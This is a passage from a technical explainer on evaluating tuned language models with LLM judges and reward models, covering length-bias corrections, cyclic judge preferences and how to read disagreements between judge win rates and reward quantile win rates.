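Any correction that uses only the judge's verdicts therefore needs an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that the correction helped when this was roughly true and hurt when it was not. In a test where elaboration added no content, it raised the share of best answers identified by 20 to 32 percentage points for five biased but otherwise competent judges. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries did tend to be better, and the correction lowered the share of the best ones identified from 52% to 43%.

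They propose two ways to avoid relying on this assumption. One is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Because the content is equally good in both, the verdicts measure the bias directly. An evaluator of a tuned model could test for format bias in the same way, by rewriting some reference responses as lists without changing their content. Scoring both versions with the reward as well would show whether the judge and the reward share the bias.

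The other option is to apply the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected verdicts do. With at least ten trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But even with 40, only 59% of the corrections that should have passed did. *DIAL* similarly uses a limited number of human comparisons to relate order-corrected verdicts from several judges to human preferences.

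### When preferences go in circles

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case it lacks the consistent, if biased, ranking of responses assumed so far. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles among 20 models' responses to the AlpacaEval prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the responses in both orders, twice per order, and averaged each judge's probability of preferring each response.

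The study used four groups of three models, with different gaps in ability within each group, and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were cyclic or otherwise inconsistent. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of prompts when all three models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of prompts in every group. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was not much more consistent than chance.

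Order bias caused some but not all of the cycles. GPT-4-Turbo still produced cycles on prompts where swapping the order of the responses changed none of its preferences. Asking it to reason step by step reduced order bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both. Cycles may also arise because a judge weighs accuracy more heavily when comparing A with B and clarity more heavily when comparing B with C. They may be especially common when a tuned model is still close to its reference model, because the two models' responses are often similar in quality.

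If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single quality scale can fit its preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Without that scale, a quantile has no natural meaning. For example, if the reference model gives these three responses equally often, each beats one of the others, loses to one and ties with itself. Each therefore wins 50% of comparisons with a random reference response, and none is the best or the worst.

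Now suppose that a tuned response beats A and B but loses to C. Its random-sample win rate is 67%, higher than that of any reference response, including C. An evaluator could rank responses by how often the judge prefers them to a random one and use a quantile of those win rates as a threshold, but a response could pass this threshold and still lose to the response at the threshold. A reward model avoids this problem because it gives each response one fixed score, though that score may be wrong.

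The judge's random-sample win rate is still well defined when preferences are cyclic, because it averages over opponents. But a ranking of several models may depend on the opponent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the opponent each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% kept the same rank between any two rankings. Sampling noise could also have caused some of these changes, especially among models of similar ability.

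The average win rates of whole models formed no cycles, but they were not fully consistent with a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. A gap this small can arise without cycles, since win rates averaged over prompts can deviate from the formula even if the judge follows it on every prompt.

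Correcting for length improved AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking more than comparing every pair of models did. The length correction raised the correlation between the two rankings from 81.4% to 95.0%. Comparing every pair, instead of comparing each model with the same opponent, then raised it only to 96.4%. The 2026 study of anchor models also found that the choice of a single opponent matters.

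*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) reports that 68% of responses belonged to non-transitive groups when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. This figure is not comparable with the 4% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo. *ELSPR* compared seven responses to each prompt, and one inconsistency can place several responses in the same group. It also counted cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge that can't detect small differences could produce this pattern without any real cycle.

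They then removed the comparisons that caused inconsistency from a smaller judge's training data. The share of responses in non-transitive groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points, to 67.1%. More consistent preferences are not necessarily more accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle, even though the longer response is sometimes worse.

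### Four combinations of high and low

In the table, a judge's random-sample win rate and a reward's quantile win rate can each be high or low. "High" means clearly above the reference model's own win rate, and "low" means near or below it. The reference model's win rate is about 50% against random responses and 15% against the 85th quantile.

| Judge against random responses | Reward against the 85th quantile | Possible explanations | Check that would help decide |
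|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Better responses, or a bias that the judge and the reward share | Ask people to compare the responses, and test both scorers on two formats of the same content |
| High | Low | Fewer bad responses but no more excellent ones, or a bias that only the judge has | Calculate the reward's win rate against random responses |
| Low | High | More excellent responses but also more bad ones, or errors that only the reward makes | Calculate the reward's win rate against random responses, then ask people about pairs on which the scorers disagree |
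| Low | Low | Little change from the reference model, worse responses, or an improvement that neither scorer recognises | Check the KL divergence and the training reward, then ask people to compare the responses |

The reward's win rate against random responses is useful in both mixed cases because comparing it with the reward's win rate against high-reward responses keeps the scorer fixed. Suppose the win rate is 70% against random responses under the judge and 12% at the 85th quantile under the reward. If the reward's win rate against random responses is also about 70%, the tuned model has probably improved its typical responses without producing excellent ones more often. If it is 50%, the model has improved according to the judge but not according to the reward.

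Sometimes the two published win rates are enough to prove that the judge and the reward disagree. If the same scorer were used for both and there were no ties, the win rate against random responses would have to be at least 0.85 times the win rate at the 85th quantile. So if the win rate under the reward is 70% at that quantile, it must be at least 59.5% against random responses. If the win rate against random responses is only 45% under the judge, the two scorers must disagree, assuming that the threshold is accurate and sampling noise is small.

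To find out whether the judge or the reward is right more often, people need to compare only the pairs of responses on which the two pick different winners. With 100 such pairs, the share of human choices that match the judge has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. These comparisons can't detect a bias that the judge and the reward share, because it makes both pick the same wrong response. To find a shared bias, people also have to compare pairs on which the judge and the reward agree, especially those in which the winning response is longer or more heavily formatted.
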